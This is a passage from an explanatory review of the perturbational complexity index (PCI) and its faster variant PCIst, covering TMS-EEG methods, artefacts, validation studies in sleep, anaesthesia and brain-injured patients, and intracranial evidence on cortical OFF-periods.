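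The next step is to distinguish each source's response to the pulse from its ordinary fluctuations. The researchers compared its activity with the period before the pulse using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the data to estimate how large chance fluctuations can be. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?*, a later study that used PCI, describes the rule. A computer resamples the baseline many times and records the largest value each time. A source counts as active at a given moment only if its activity exceeds 99% of these maximums.

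Using the maximum makes the test strict. A grid of 1,000 sources and 300 moments has 300,000 entries. If each entry had a separate 1% chance of a false alarm, about 3,000 entries would be marked active by chance, and their random scatter would raise the complexity score. With a threshold based on maximum values, the chance of any false alarm in the whole grid is about 1%, provided the baseline is a fair sample of the background activity.

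The result is a binary matrix, which Casali and colleagues write as SS(x,t). Each row is a source x and each column a moment t during about the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. An entry is 1 if the source is significantly active at that moment and 0 otherwise. The researchers sort the rows by their total activity, which places the inactive sources together, and then compute the matrix's Lempel-Ziv complexity.

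### The formula

PCI is the Lempel-Ziv count divided by the count expected from a random matrix with the same size and the same proportion of 1s:

PCI = c_L × log2 L / (L × H(L))

H(L) = −p1 log2 p1 − (1 − p1) log2(1 − p1)

Here L is the number of entries in the matrix, c_L is the number of distinct patterns that the Lempel-Ziv algorithm finds in it, and p1 is the fraction of entries that are 1. H(L) is the source entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a single entry when only p1 is known. H(L) is 1 when half the entries are 1s and approaches 0 when nearly all the entries are the same. Dividing by H(L) serves much the same purpose as the shuffled copy in LZc.

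For example, suppose a matrix has 300,000 entries and 20% of them are 1s. Its source entropy is 0.72, and a random matrix of this kind would contain about 11,900 patterns. If the algorithm finds 6,000, the PCI is 0.50. If only 2% of the entries are 1s, the source entropy is 0.14 and a random matrix would contain about 2,330 patterns, so 1,170 patterns give the same PCI.

A local response gets a low score because its 1s are confined to a few rows and most rows contain only 0s, which makes the matrix much easier to compress than if the same number of 1s were scattered all over it. A weak response does not get a low score merely because it contains few 1s.

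The division is unreliable when there is hardly any response, because H(L) is then close to 0 and a few stray 1s can change the result a lot. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* accepted only matrices with a source entropy above 0.08, so at least about 1% of the entries had to be 1s.

The Lempel-Ziv calculation is fairly short. EBRAINS's open notebook *Lempel Ziv Perturbational Complexity Index* goes through it step by step, starting from source estimates that the user must supply. Most of the work, and most of the choices that could affect the result, come before that point.

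### Three recordings from one person

Casali and colleagues illustrate the index with three recordings from a healthy volunteer. They give the strength of each pulse as the electric field it induces at the cortex, in volts per metre.

| State | Pulse | Response | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 90 V/m | Many areas, active at different times | 0.51 |
| NREM sleep | 90 V/m | Local and brief | 0.21 |
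| NREM sleep | 160 V/m | Widespread and uniform | 0.23 |

When the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a chain of activity that reached many areas at different times. During deep sleep, the same pulse affected only the area around the stimulated site, and the response soon died away. Researchers usually interpret this as a loss of integration in the sleeping brain, because activity in one area no longer had much effect on the others.

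The stronger pulse tests whether the score was low only because the earlier pulse was too weak for a sleeping brain. It triggered a large slow wave, and many regions were active together for a few hundred milliseconds. This time the sleeping brain lacked differentiation, and the rows of the matrix were so similar that they compressed well. PCI therefore hardly changed, whereas a measure of how far the response spread would have been high.

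The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the stimulation site changed along with the strength. According to the study's protocol, the weaker pulses during sleep went to the premotor cortex and the stronger ones to the midline sensorimotor cortex. This probably matters little, since neither site nor strength significantly affected PCI in healthy people who were awake.

### PCIst, a faster version

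Renzo Comolatti and colleagues introduced PCIst (the "st" stands for state transitions) in 2019. The method works directly on electrode voltages, so it doesn't need a model of the head or an estimate of the cortical sources.

It first reduces the averaged response to its principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the channels, with weights chosen so that as few components as possible capture most of the response. One component is enough if all the channels rise and fall together, but several are needed if different parts of the scalp follow different time courses. Comolatti and colleagues keep enough components to account for 99% of the response and drop any that are barely stronger than the baseline.

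For each component, a computer then builds a distance matrix of the differences in the component's value between every pair of moments. Two moments count as the same state if their values differ by less than a threshold ε. For each moment, the computer counts how often the component leaves or re-enters that moment's state, then averages the counts over all moments.

If ε is 2, a component with the values 0, 4, 0, 4 at four successive moments changes state three times, whichever moment the computer starts from. A component with the values 0, 4, 4, 4 changes state once.

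Ongoing activity also fluctuates, so the computer does the same for the period before the pulse and subtracts the result:

ΔNST_n = max over ε of [NST_n,response(ε) − k × NST_n,baseline(ε)]

PCIst = ΔNST_1 + ΔNST_2 + … + ΔNST_N

NST_n is the average number of state transitions in component n, and N is the number of components. The algorithm tries many values of ε and uses the one that gives the largest difference. Because of the constant k, normally 1.2, a response adds to the score only if it has clearly more state transitions than the baseline.

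PCIst can therefore be low for the same two reasons as PCI. A uniform response has few components to add up, and a weak or brief one has few transitions beyond those in the baseline. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* gives much the same interpretation.

The calculation takes less than a second, so researchers could in principle check the score while the patient is still in the laboratory. It also works with fewer electrodes, with electrodes placed inside the brain, and in animals. It avoids errors from the source model, which can be serious when an injury has changed the shape of the brain.

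Without source modelling, however, researchers cannot tell which parts of the cortex responded. PCIst also has no fixed maximum, so its values depend more on the recording. In the mouse study, it averaged 45.5 in awake animals and 16.5 under the anaesthetic isoflurane. These numbers have no direct equivalent on the PCI scale, and a PCIst cut-off from one set-up may not be valid for another.

### Finding a site that responds

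Neither version gives a meaningful score if the pulse does not excite the cortex. Before recording, researchers adjust the coil's position and angle and the strength of the pulse until they see a clear early response. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* required an initial peak-to-peak response of at least 10 microvolts within 20 pulses, and excluded three of its 25 healthy participants for not reaching it. A navigation system tracks the coil relative to a scan of the person's brain to help keep it on target.

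Brain injury makes this harder. Ziemann and colleagues mention three cases in which pulses to dead tissue evoked no response. Casali and colleagues avoided lesions visible on brain scans and aimed to stimulate four sites in each patient, two on each side, but skull damage and surgical drains sometimes made a site inaccessible.

Even tissue that looks healthy can give a misleading response. Ziemann and colleagues describe a patient whose stroke, deep in one side of the brain, had disconnected an intact area of cortex. Pulses to that area evoked a large slow wave like those of sleep, but the response was normal when the researchers moved the coil away from it. A low score from one site may therefore reflect local damage in a brain that works well enough elsewhere.

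For this reason, researchers usually stimulate several sites and keep the highest score, as *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* explains. *PerBrain*, a protocol for following patients after brain injury, specifies up to six sites, field strengths of 120 to 200 V/m and 150 to 250 clean responses per site. Keeping the highest score makes sense if a conscious brain can produce a complex response from at least one healthy site. But the highest of six scores tends to exceed a single score by chance alone, so any cut-off should come from people tested the same way.

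### Muscles and clicks

Casali and colleagues write that noise and muscle activity have minimal influence on PCI. This is true of muscle activity unrelated to the pulse, because averaging removes most of it. But the pulse can also make muscles in the scalp and face contract at the same time after every pulse, and averaging preserves this activity.

According to Ziemann and colleagues, these contractions can begin less than 2 milliseconds after the pulse, last for tens of milliseconds and produce signals far larger than the brain's response. The pulse can also trigger a blink that peaks 60 to 140 milliseconds later. Software can remove part of this contamination, but the most common method works best when artefacts are independent of the brain's response, and these are not. The method may also remove some of the brain's response. Ziemann and colleagues therefore recommend preventing muscle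 activity, for instance by slightly turning or moving the coil. Stimulating near the midline of the head also helps, because it is further from the large muscles at the sides.

Sound is a more awkward problem because the brain really does respond to it. The coil clicks loudly with each pulse, and people can also feel the pulse on their scalp. Both sensations evoke a wave that spreads over much of the scalp and is negative after about 100 milliseconds and positive after about 200. Casali and colleagues found that PCI grew at similar rates in conscious and unconscious people immediately after the pulse, and that the rates differed most between 50 and 150 milliseconds, which is when the negative part of the wave occurs. If the brain processes the click differently when it is awake, part of the difference in PCI could come from hearing.

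Researchers mask the click by playing noise through earphones, ideally with the same mix of frequencies as the click, and put a thin layer of foam under the coil to stop sound travelling through bone. *Isolating sensory artifacts in the suprathreshold TMS-EEG signal over DLPFC* compared responses with and without masking after pulses to the left side of the frontal cortex. Masking did not significantly change the response at the stimulated site, or the whole-scalp response from 25 to 80 milliseconds. It did change the whole-scalp response when the researchers included later activity, particularly the negative wave at about 100 milliseconds. The early part of the response thus seems fairly safe from sensory contamination, but PCI also includes the later part.

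Ziemann and colleagues know of no attempt at masking that has blocked the sensations completely. Some researchers therefore add a sham condition, with a similar click and a mild electric shock to the scalp but no stimulation of the cortex. *Characterising the contribution of auditory and somatosensory inputs to TMS-evoked potentials* cites several studies in which real pulses to different areas evoked responses that strongly resembled those to a sham. This resemblance also complicates the finding that PCI barely depends on the site of the pulse, because a sensory response common to all sites would make their scores more alike.

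Subtracting the sham response from the real one would solve the problem if the sham reproduced the sensations exactly and the sensory response added to the direct response to the pulse. *Investigating the effects of TMS-related somatosensory inputs on TMS-evoked potentials* found evidence against a significant interaction between scalp sensations and the direct response, which supports the assumption that they add. Matching the sensations is still hard. Ziemann and colleagues note that people respond less strongly to a pulse when they can predict its timing, so the sensory response can vary even when the pulse doesn't.

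### Does a high score prove integration?

Casali and colleagues argue that PCI is high only when the pulse reaches many integrated areas that react differently from one another. The formula alone does not guarantee this, since a matrix of random digits would score about 1. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* interprets a PCI of 0 as a completely integrated system and a PCI of 1 as a completely segregated or random one, with normal waking in between.

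That reading fits the formula but not the experiment. If the brain's regions were completely separate, the response to a pulse would stay in the stimulated region and the score would be low, as it was with the weaker pulse during sleep. The evidence for integration comes from the earlier steps, which select activity that reliably follows the pulse. If the artefacts are controlled, a high score shows that the stimulated area affects many others and that they respond in different ways.

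Integration also requires that the parts of a system affect one another. A region might have one-way connections to twenty others, which have no connections among themselves and none leading back. If each of the twenty responds with its own delay and rhythm, a pulse to the first region produces a widespread, varied response and a high PCI, even though none of the twenty affects the rest of the system.

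In the human cortex, by contrast, connections between areas commonly run in both directions, and Casali and colleagues point out that scores diverge at about the time when signals could have travelled back and forth. Mutual influence is therefore a reasonable explanation for a high score, but the index does not test for it. Pulsing several sites could partly test for it by showing whether influence also runs the other way, but keeping only the highest score discards that information.

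Researchers can study the effect of connections directly in computer models. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* simulated pulses to each of 90 regions in models of individual people's brains, and scored the responses with a measure based on PCIst. The average score was 130 for healthy controls, 122 for patients in a minimally conscious state and 116 for patients in a vegetative state. The study traces these differences to the strength and direction of the influences between regions in each model. However, the groups' scores overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 22 to 28. A link between connections and complexity also does not show that a high score requires regions to influence each other.

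## How well does the perturbational index tell conscious from unconscious people?

In the first test of the perturbational complexity index (PCI), the scores of conscious and unconscious people did not overlap. Casali and colleagues computed the index for 208 sessions with 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients who had come out of a coma after a severe brain injury. Each session gave one score, and the ranges below cover all the sessions in a group.

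| Group | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Healthy, lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Healthy, NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Healthy, deeply sedated with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Healthy, anaesthetised with propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Healthy, anaesthetised with xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
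| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |

In healthy people, the highest PCI score in deep sleep or anaesthesia was 0.31, and the lowest waking score was 0.44. Sleep and three drugs all lowered PCI to a similar level, so the drop is unlikely to be a side effect of one drug. Scores under light sedation fell between 0.31 and 0.44. At that dose, the volunteers responded only to prodding or to hearing their name called loudly or repeatedly.

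The gap was much narrower in patients. The highest score in the vegetative state was 0.31 and the lowest in the minimally conscious state was 0.32. With only six patients in each group, one more patient could easily have produced an overlap.

Almost everyone with a high score could also respond in some way. The two locked-in patients, for example, communicated by moving their eyes up and down. A measure of responsiveness could therefore have given much the same results. The clearest exception was one volunteer in REM sleep, who scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking. Casali and colleagues recognised that one dreamer was not enough, and called for tests in more people who were conscious but disconnected from their surroundings, including people under ketamine.

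### Unresponsive but dreaming

Ketamine can make people completely unresponsive while they have vivid dreams. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) used it to separate consciousness from responsiveness. They randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to the three drugs, six to each, and increased the dose until the volunteers no longer reacted to any stimulus. They measured PCI before and during anaesthesia, and asked the volunteers about their experiences a few minutes after they could respond again.

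| Drug | Mean PCI awake (range) | Mean PCI unresponsive (range) | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 (0.42–0.59) | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | No experience |
| Xenon | 0.47 (0.44–0.53) | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | No experience, though one person had a vague impression of feeling something just before waking |
| Ketamine | 0.48 (0.41–0.58) | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | Long, vivid dreams in all six people |

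PCI stayed close to its waking level under ketamine, although the volunteers were as unresponsive as those in the other two groups, so it does not simply measure whether someone can respond. Some other proposed markers of consciousness do not distinguish ketamine from propofol. Sarasso and colleagues cite earlier findings that both drugs suppress the P3b, a late brain response to sounds, and weaken connections between the front and back of the brain. These markers may reflect contact with the surroundings, which people lack while dreaming.

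Slow waves appeared in the resting EEG with all three drugs, so their presence does not explain the result either. But they were much rarer under ketamine, at about 3 per minute, than under propofol (13) or xenon (24).

The main weakness of the experiment is that everyone who received ketamine dreamed and nobody who received the other drugs reported an experience. The difference in PCI could therefore come from some effect of the drugs on the cortex that is unrelated to experience. Xenon and ketamine both block NMDA receptors, which rules out one such effect, but the drugs differ in other ways. A stronger test would compare people in the same state, such as NREM sleepers who do and do not report an experience when woken.

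### What if people forget?

Sarasso and colleagues acknowledge that people can forget experiences or make them up on waking, but they argue fairly convincingly that the ketamine group probably didn't invent theirs. The volunteers told structured, emotional stories and confirmed them an hour later. Four of the six also hallucinated or saw the room distorted as they woke up, but they could distinguish this phase from the long dream before it.

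Their reply about forgetting is weaker. They argue that all 12 people in the propofol and xenon groups are unlikely to have forgotten their experiences, since they were healthy, had received a single drug and answered questions soon after waking. But propofol and midazolam both interfere with forming new memories, even in healthy people and at doses that leave them awake.

Forgetting would be especially hard to detect if it accompanied low PCI. Storing a memory might require the same widespread interaction between cortical areas that produces a high score. If so, people with low scores could have simple experiences and forget them immediately. PCI would then perfectly match later reports, and testing more people in the same way would not reveal the error. The isolated forearm technique could help because it doesn't depend on memory, but it would still miss anyone who was dreaming and could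 not hear the command.

Sarasso and colleagues answer that reports after waking are the only behavioural evidence of experience in people who are unresponsive, and that dream researchers depend on them too. That is a good reason to use reports, but the experiments show that PCI predicts whether people will later report an experience, which is slightly different from predicting whether they had one.

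### A cut-off of 0.31

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, turned PCI into a yes-or-no test. They began with a benchmark group of 150 people, both healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could communicate. All of them could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. The conscious states were waking, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia. The unconscious states were NREM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon.

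The researchers chose the cut-off using a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of conscious people who score above it (the sensitivity) and the share of unconscious people who do (the false-positive rate). A cut-off of 0.31 classified everyone in the benchmark correctly. This 100% accuracy is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers measured it in the same people they used to choose the cut-off.

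They then applied the cut-off to 81 patients who could not communicate, using each patient's highest score. It detected 36 of the 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, a sensitivity of 94.7%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%.

A Moscow team repeated the test with the same cut-off and kind of equipment in 24 patients injured between two months and almost five years earlier (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*). PCI was above the cut-off in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients, and in one patient who had emerged from that state. Together, this study and the earlier one detected 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients. Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, also found high scores in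 all their minimally conscious patients, even when the resting EEG suggested otherwise.

Much of this evidence comes from connected research groups. Marcello Massimini is the last author of the 2013, 2015 and 2016 studies, which share several other authors. Silvia Casarotto, the first author of the 2016 study, was one of the two people who analysed the Moscow data. The analysts did not know the patients' diagnoses and could not adjust the cut-off to suit the results, which protects the analysis from bias. But experimenters still make choices during the recording, such as where to aim the coil and when to stop looking for a better response. A replication by researchers with no connection to the original group would be more convincing.

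### Vegetative patients with high scores

Casarotto and colleagues also tested 43 patients in a vegetative state. The pulse evoked no measurable response in 13 of them. Another 21 had low-complexity responses, like those of people in deep sleep, and the remaining 9 (21%) scored above the cut-off. In Moscow, 4 of 11 vegetative patients scored above the cut-off.

The high-scoring vegetative patients in Moscow had PCI values from 0.45 to 0.56, while the other seven scored from 0.20 to 0.26. The two groups had similar total scores on standard behavioural tests. PCI clearly detects a difference between these patients that their behaviour does not reveal, but it is much harder to establish that the difference is consciousness.

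The 21% found in 2016 doesn't show how many of the high-scoring patients were conscious. Suppose that 20 of every 100 vegetative patients are conscious. With a sensitivity of about 95%, PCI would detect 19 of them, and a false-positive rate of 2% among the other 80 would add roughly two more. Now suppose that only 5 of every 100 are conscious. PCI would detect nearly all 5, and a false-positive rate of 17% among the other 95 would add 16. Both cases give about 21 high scores per 100 patients, but a patient with a high score would probably be conscious in the first case and unconscious in the second.

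The benchmark had no false positives, which favours the first case. However, nobody in the benchmark was unconscious because of a brain injury, since everyone in it had to be able to communicate. A healthy brain in deep sleep responds to a pulse in a simple way, but an injured brain might fail to support consciousness for some other reason while part of its cortex still responds in a complex way. The false-positive rate in such brains is unknown, and researchers can't measure it without another way to tell who is conscious.

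The patients' later outcomes provide some indirect evidence. Of the eight high-scoring vegetative patients in the 2016 study whose outcome was known, six progressed to a minimally conscious state. In Moscow, one of three such patients did so within six months. One of the two who did not improve had the highest score of any vegetative patient, 0.56. Sinitsyn and colleagues point out that the difference between one in three and six in eight could easily be due to chance.

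Recovery also does not prove that a patient was conscious on the day of the test. A brain with healthier connections may be more likely both to score high and to regain consciousness later. A patient who never improves could have been conscious all along but permanently unable to move or speak because of damage. The outcomes are more useful for judging how well PCI predicts recovery than how well it measures present consciousness.

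Sinitsyn and colleagues reply that high scores have always accompanied consciousness when researchers could check. They therefore consider it "parsimonious" to assume that high-scoring vegetative patients have a capacity for consciousness. This seems a reasonable basis for doctors to treat such patients with caution and for trying harder to communicate with them. It is less persuasive as a basis for diagnosis, because the cases researchers could check did not include brains like theirs.

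The word "capacity" is also somewhat ambiguous, because a patient could have the capacity for consciousness without being conscious during the test. The benchmark appears to support the stronger conclusion that people with high scores are conscious at the time, since its high scores went together with experiences that people reported.

Casali and colleagues proposed a more direct check, which is to measure PCI in patients who seem vegetative but show consistent brain activity when asked to perform a mental task, such as imagining a movement. High PCI in these patients would support using it to detect consciousness in people who show no outward signs of it. The check wouldn't show how often PCI is high in unconscious patients, because patients who fail the task may still be conscious.

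### When a low score is wrong

A low score is also hard to interpret in a damaged brain, because the pulse may have missed healthy cortex. Stimulating several sites makes this less likely, but isn't always possible. In the 2016 study, about 71% of patients received pulses at three or more sites. In the Moscow study, only 2 of 24 did, and half were tested at a single site because of lesions, tiredness or restlessness. The only minimally conscious patient who scored below the cut-off, at 0.27, was among those tested at a single site. Sinitsyn and colleagues acknowledge that testing so few sites may have lowered some scores.

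The 13 vegetative patients with no measurable response present a different problem, because the procedure used in Moscow assigns a PCI of 0, below the cut-off, to any recording without a significant response. A zero could mean that the cortex is too badly damaged to support consciousness, which is plausible for many of these patients, since lack of oxygen was their most common cause of injury. It could also mean that the pulse did not excite the cortex, in which case the test has failed and provides no evidence about consciousness.

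The sensitivity of about 94% comes from patients who showed at least some behavioural signs of awareness, so it may also be too optimistic for patients who show none, who need the test most. Those among them who are conscious may have more extensive injuries, so PCI could miss more of them. For these reasons, a low score is weaker evidence of unconsciousness than a high score is of consciousness.

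### Lower scores in Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease provide another test, because many are clearly conscious even though the disease has damaged their cortex. Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, compared 28 patients with 27 healthy people, using PCIst, a faster version of the index. PCIst averaged 20.1 in the patients and 28.2 in the healthy group. It was lower in the patients at both stimulation sites, one in the motor cortex and one in the parietal lobe.

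Hagan and colleagues suggest that the lower scores reflect damage to conscious mental processes. Early Alzheimer's disease impairs attention, working memory, planning and memory for events, while largely sparing abilities that rely less on consciousness, such as well-practised skills. But someone who forgets this morning's conversation is not necessarily less conscious during the next one. The disease may have made these people less able to use their experiences without affecting whether they have them.

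A simpler explanation is that PCIst partly measures the health of cortical networks. Alzheimer's disease destroys connections between neurons and shrinks the cortex, which also leaves it further from the coil and the electrodes. Either change could weaken or simplify the response to a pulse in someone who is fully conscious. Consciousness and healthy cortical networks normally occur together, so it is hard to tell which one the index tracks. The index falls within minutes or hours when a healthy brain is asleep or anaesthetised, so lasting damage can't explain all of its changes. But damage may lower the score further, or lower it when consciousness is intact.

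A small study of severe Alzheimer's disease shows how a low score could mislead doctors. *Assessing awareness in severe Alzheimer's disease* (Huntley, Bor and colleagues, 2023) reports PCIst scores from 16.5 to 22.7 in three patients. An earlier study had placed the threshold for consciousness at about 21.25, so all three were near or below it. Five of the six healthy older people scored between 34.4 and 44.6, but the sixth, though awake, scored 13.2, lower than any of the patients.

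The threshold may not apply to these recordings, because it was derived from 19-channel EEG and Huntley and colleagues used 63 channels. They also caution that researchers do not yet know how much PCIst normally varies in older people or in people with dementia. Still, the score of 13.2 is an apparent false negative in someone with no known brain damage. It would be unsafe to conclude from the patients' scores that severe dementia brings people close to unconsciousness.

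There is also evidence that the original PCI does not simply measure mental ability. In Moscow, the highest score, 0.61, came from a minimally conscious patient who showed only signs of awareness that do not involve language. The patient who had emerged from the minimally conscious state scored 0.52. Minimally conscious patients with language-related signs did not score significantly higher than those without. These groups had only eight and four patients, but the results suggest that a severely disabled patient can still have a high PCI. This supports using a cut-off to detect consciousness, but makes it harder to interpret differences above the cut-off as degrees of consciousness.

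### How close is PCI to clinical use?

A test of consciousness could help doctors most in the first days after an injury, when they have to estimate a patient's chances and families face decisions about treatment. But most research has tested patients weeks, months or years later. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes a critically ill patient in whom TMS-EEG revealed possible signs of consciousness, although other assessments pointed to a vegetative state.

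Fecchio and colleagues think the index has an advantage over tests that ask patients to perform a mental task during an fMRI or EEG recording. A conscious patient can fail such a test because of damage to hearing, language or attention, whereas a magnetic pulse acts on the cortex directly. The case shows that the measurement is possible in intensive care, but it can't show that the result was correct, for the same reason that high scores in other vegetative patients are uncertain.

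Sedatives also make PCI harder to interpret in intensive care. Propofol and midazolam are common there, and both lowered PCI in healthy volunteers, so a low score could reflect the sedative rather than the injury. The Moscow team avoided this by testing only patients who had taken no drugs affecting the nervous system for at least a week, but critically ill patients often can't go that long without them.

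The test is also difficult to carry out. Ziemann and colleagues note that PCI requires at least 60 EEG channels and a complicated analysis, which may restrict it to academic hospitals. In Moscow, the recordings took up to three hours per patient, including attaching the electrodes. Some patients can't have the test at all. Huntley and colleagues, for instance, did not use TMS on a patient with a history of seizures.

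PCIst would make the test easier. Ziemann and colleagues cite a comparison in which its sensitivity was 91.9%, slightly below that of the original index. They also describe studies in which PCIst predicted recovery and patients with higher scores responded better to treatment with repeated magnetic pulses. PCIst performed best when researchers restricted the EEG to 9 to 12 Hz, but this setting needs confirmation in new patients before doctors rely on it.

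Clinical guidelines have so far given PCI only cautious support. Sinitsyn and colleagues report that the guidelines describe it as able to distinguish minimally conscious from vegetative patients "to a mildly important degree". For now, its most defensible use is alongside repeated behavioural examinations and other brain tests. A high score in an unresponsive patient would then be a reason to look again for signs of awareness.

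## What do electrodes inside the brain reveal about why complexity collapses?

PCI falls in deep sleep, under several anaesthetics and in most vegetative patients, although the cortex in these states is often still active and still reacts to a pulse. This reaction does not develop into the long, varied response of a waking brain. The leading explanation is that cortical neurons respond to the pulse with a brief burst of activity and then fall silent for roughly a tenth of a second, a silence called an OFF-period. OFF-periods are hard to detect from the scalp, so much of the evidence comes from electrodes implanted in rats, mice and people with epilepsy.

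### How a brief silence could break the chain

During NREM sleep, neurons in the cortex and thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) alternate between active and silent states, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds. A network that does this is called bistable. According to *Cortical activity upon awakening from sleep reveals consistent spatio-temporal gradients across sleep*, any local burst of activity in a bistable cortex, whether spontaneous or triggered by a sound or a pulse, eventually pushes the cortex into the silent state.

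The likely cause is a change in how neurons recover from firing. When a neuron fires, potassium channels open, and the current through them makes the neuron less likely to fire again. During waking, chemicals released by brainstem cells keep this current weak. At sleep onset, the levels of these chemicals change and the current becomes stronger, so a bigger burst of firing leads to a deeper silence. The chemical balance is different again in REM sleep, when the cortex is not bistable. This fits the high PCI of the one dreaming volunteer whom Casali and colleagues tested in REM sleep.

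The silence matters mainly because the activity that follows it no longer depends on the pulse. Suppose a pulse to area A excites area B 20 milliseconds later. In a waking brain, B passes the activity on to other areas, which send signals back, and the timing of all these signals depends on the pulse. If B falls silent instead, this exchange stops. Neurons in B soon become as active as before, but they fire at times that vary randomly from one pulse to the next.

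Researchers use phase-locking to measure how long the trace lasts. They find the phase of the signal (its position in the wave's cycle) at each moment after every pulse, and calculate

PLF(t) = |(1/N) × Σ e^(iφ_k(t))|

where φ_k(t) is the phase at time t after pulse k, and N is the number of pulses. The phase-locking factor (PLF) is 1 if the phase at that moment is the same after every pulse, and close to 0 if the phases are random. Because 30 random phases still give about 0.16 on average, researchers only count values that clearly exceed those from before the pulse.

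OFF-periods could lower PCI by giving many areas the same simple slow wave, which compresses well. They could also lower it by ending phase-locking early, since activity that isn't phase-locked mostly cancels out when researchers average the responses.

### Pulses through implanted electrodes

In *Bistability breaks-off deterministic responses to intracortical stimulation during non-REM sleep* (2015), Pigorini, Sarasso and colleagues tested this explanation in eight people with epilepsy who already had depth electrodes. The researchers passed 30 brief pulses of 5 milliamperes between two neighbouring contacts on one electrode and recorded from the other contacts, first while the patient was awake and then during N3 sleep.

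Similar numbers of contacts responded in waking and sleep, so sleep had not simply disconnected the areas from one another. But the waking response was a series of waves lasting about 500 milliseconds, whereas the sleep response was a sharp peak within the first 50 milliseconds followed by a single slow wave. In sleep, activity above 20 Hz also dropped below its level before the pulse, which is the usual sign of an OFF-period in recordings that don't pick up individual neurons.

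The fast activity then returned to about its waking level, but the phase-locking did not. Phase-locking lasted about 200 milliseconds in sleep, compared with about 500 in waking. In every patient, contacts with earlier OFF-periods tended to lose phase-locking earlier. This timing supports the idea that OFF-periods cause the loss of phase-locking, although a third factor could in principle cause both.

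Even when the patient was awake, a few contacts next to the stimulated site showed a slow wave and a loss of fast activity, yet their phase-locking still lasted about 500 milliseconds. Pigorini and colleagues suggest that other areas, which had not fallen silent, sent the response back to these contacts. If so, a local OFF-period barely disrupts the response as long as the rest of the network sustains it.

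The developers of PCIst, the faster version of PCI, later applied it to nine such patients. At all 42 stimulation sites, the score was lower in NREM sleep than in waking, by 46.5% on average. Eight of the nine patients had appeared in earlier published work from the same Milan hospital, so this result is not independent of the previous one. But a pulse through an implanted electrode causes no click and no tap on the scalp, so the sensations that complicate TMS experiments can't explain the drop.

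Electrodes inside the brain give sparse coverage that differs between patients, because clinical needs decide where they go. The patients also have epilepsy and usually take drugs for it. NREM sleep promotes epileptic discharges between seizures while REM sleep suppresses them, as *Unstable slow oscillations couple with epileptogenic fast‐rhythm bistability in sleep‐related epilepsy* notes, so recordings from waking and sleep may also differ in their amount of epileptic activity. Pigorini and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding contacts in the seizure zone, in damaged tissue or with visible epileptic discharges. They also chose N3 over N2 partly because their patients had more discharges in N2.

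The researchers also could not wake the patients to ask about their experiences, so they relied on earlier findings that people report the least experience when woken from the first N3 sleep of the night. Their results explain why complex responses disappear in deep sleep, but the link to consciousness needs other evidence.

### Vegetative patients and dreamless sleepers

Vegetative patients can be awake and still have low scores, so the usual chemistry of sleep should not be the cause. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) used TMS and scalp EEG to look for OFF-periods in 16 of these patients. They compared the patients with 20 healthy people who were awake, eight of whom they also tested in N3 sleep. The table gives average times after a pulse to the parietal cortex, except for PCI, where the averages also include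 pulses to the frontal cortex.

| | Healthy, awake | Healthy, N3 sleep | Vegetative state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast activity starts to drop | No drop | 127 ms | 103 ms |
| Phase-locking ends | 248 ms | 168 ms | 167 ms |
| PCI stops growing | 272 ms | Not given | 197 ms |

The patients' responses closely resembled those of healthy sleepers. OFF-periods appeared in all 16 patients and at every stimulated site, even when the EEG showed no slow waves just before the pulse. PCI also stopped growing earlier in patients whose phase-locking ended earlier (R² = 0.56). This correlation is less informative than it seems, because averaging leaves little activity that could raise PCI once phase-locking ends.

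Rosanova and colleagues included only patients with a PCI below 0.31, so the study can't show whether vegetative patients with higher scores also have OFF-periods. The comparison group was healthy, so brain injury might produce OFF-periods whether or not the patient is conscious. Comparing the patients with conscious people who had similar injuries would have been a better test.

Some of the missing evidence comes from one patient who, over about two weeks, progressed from a vegetative state to a minimally conscious state and then emerged from it. The OFF-periods became weaker, phase-locking lasted longer and PCI rose to the level of healthy waking people. A fixed injury can't explain these changes, but sedation may have affected the first test, which took place only 48 hours after doctors stopped it.

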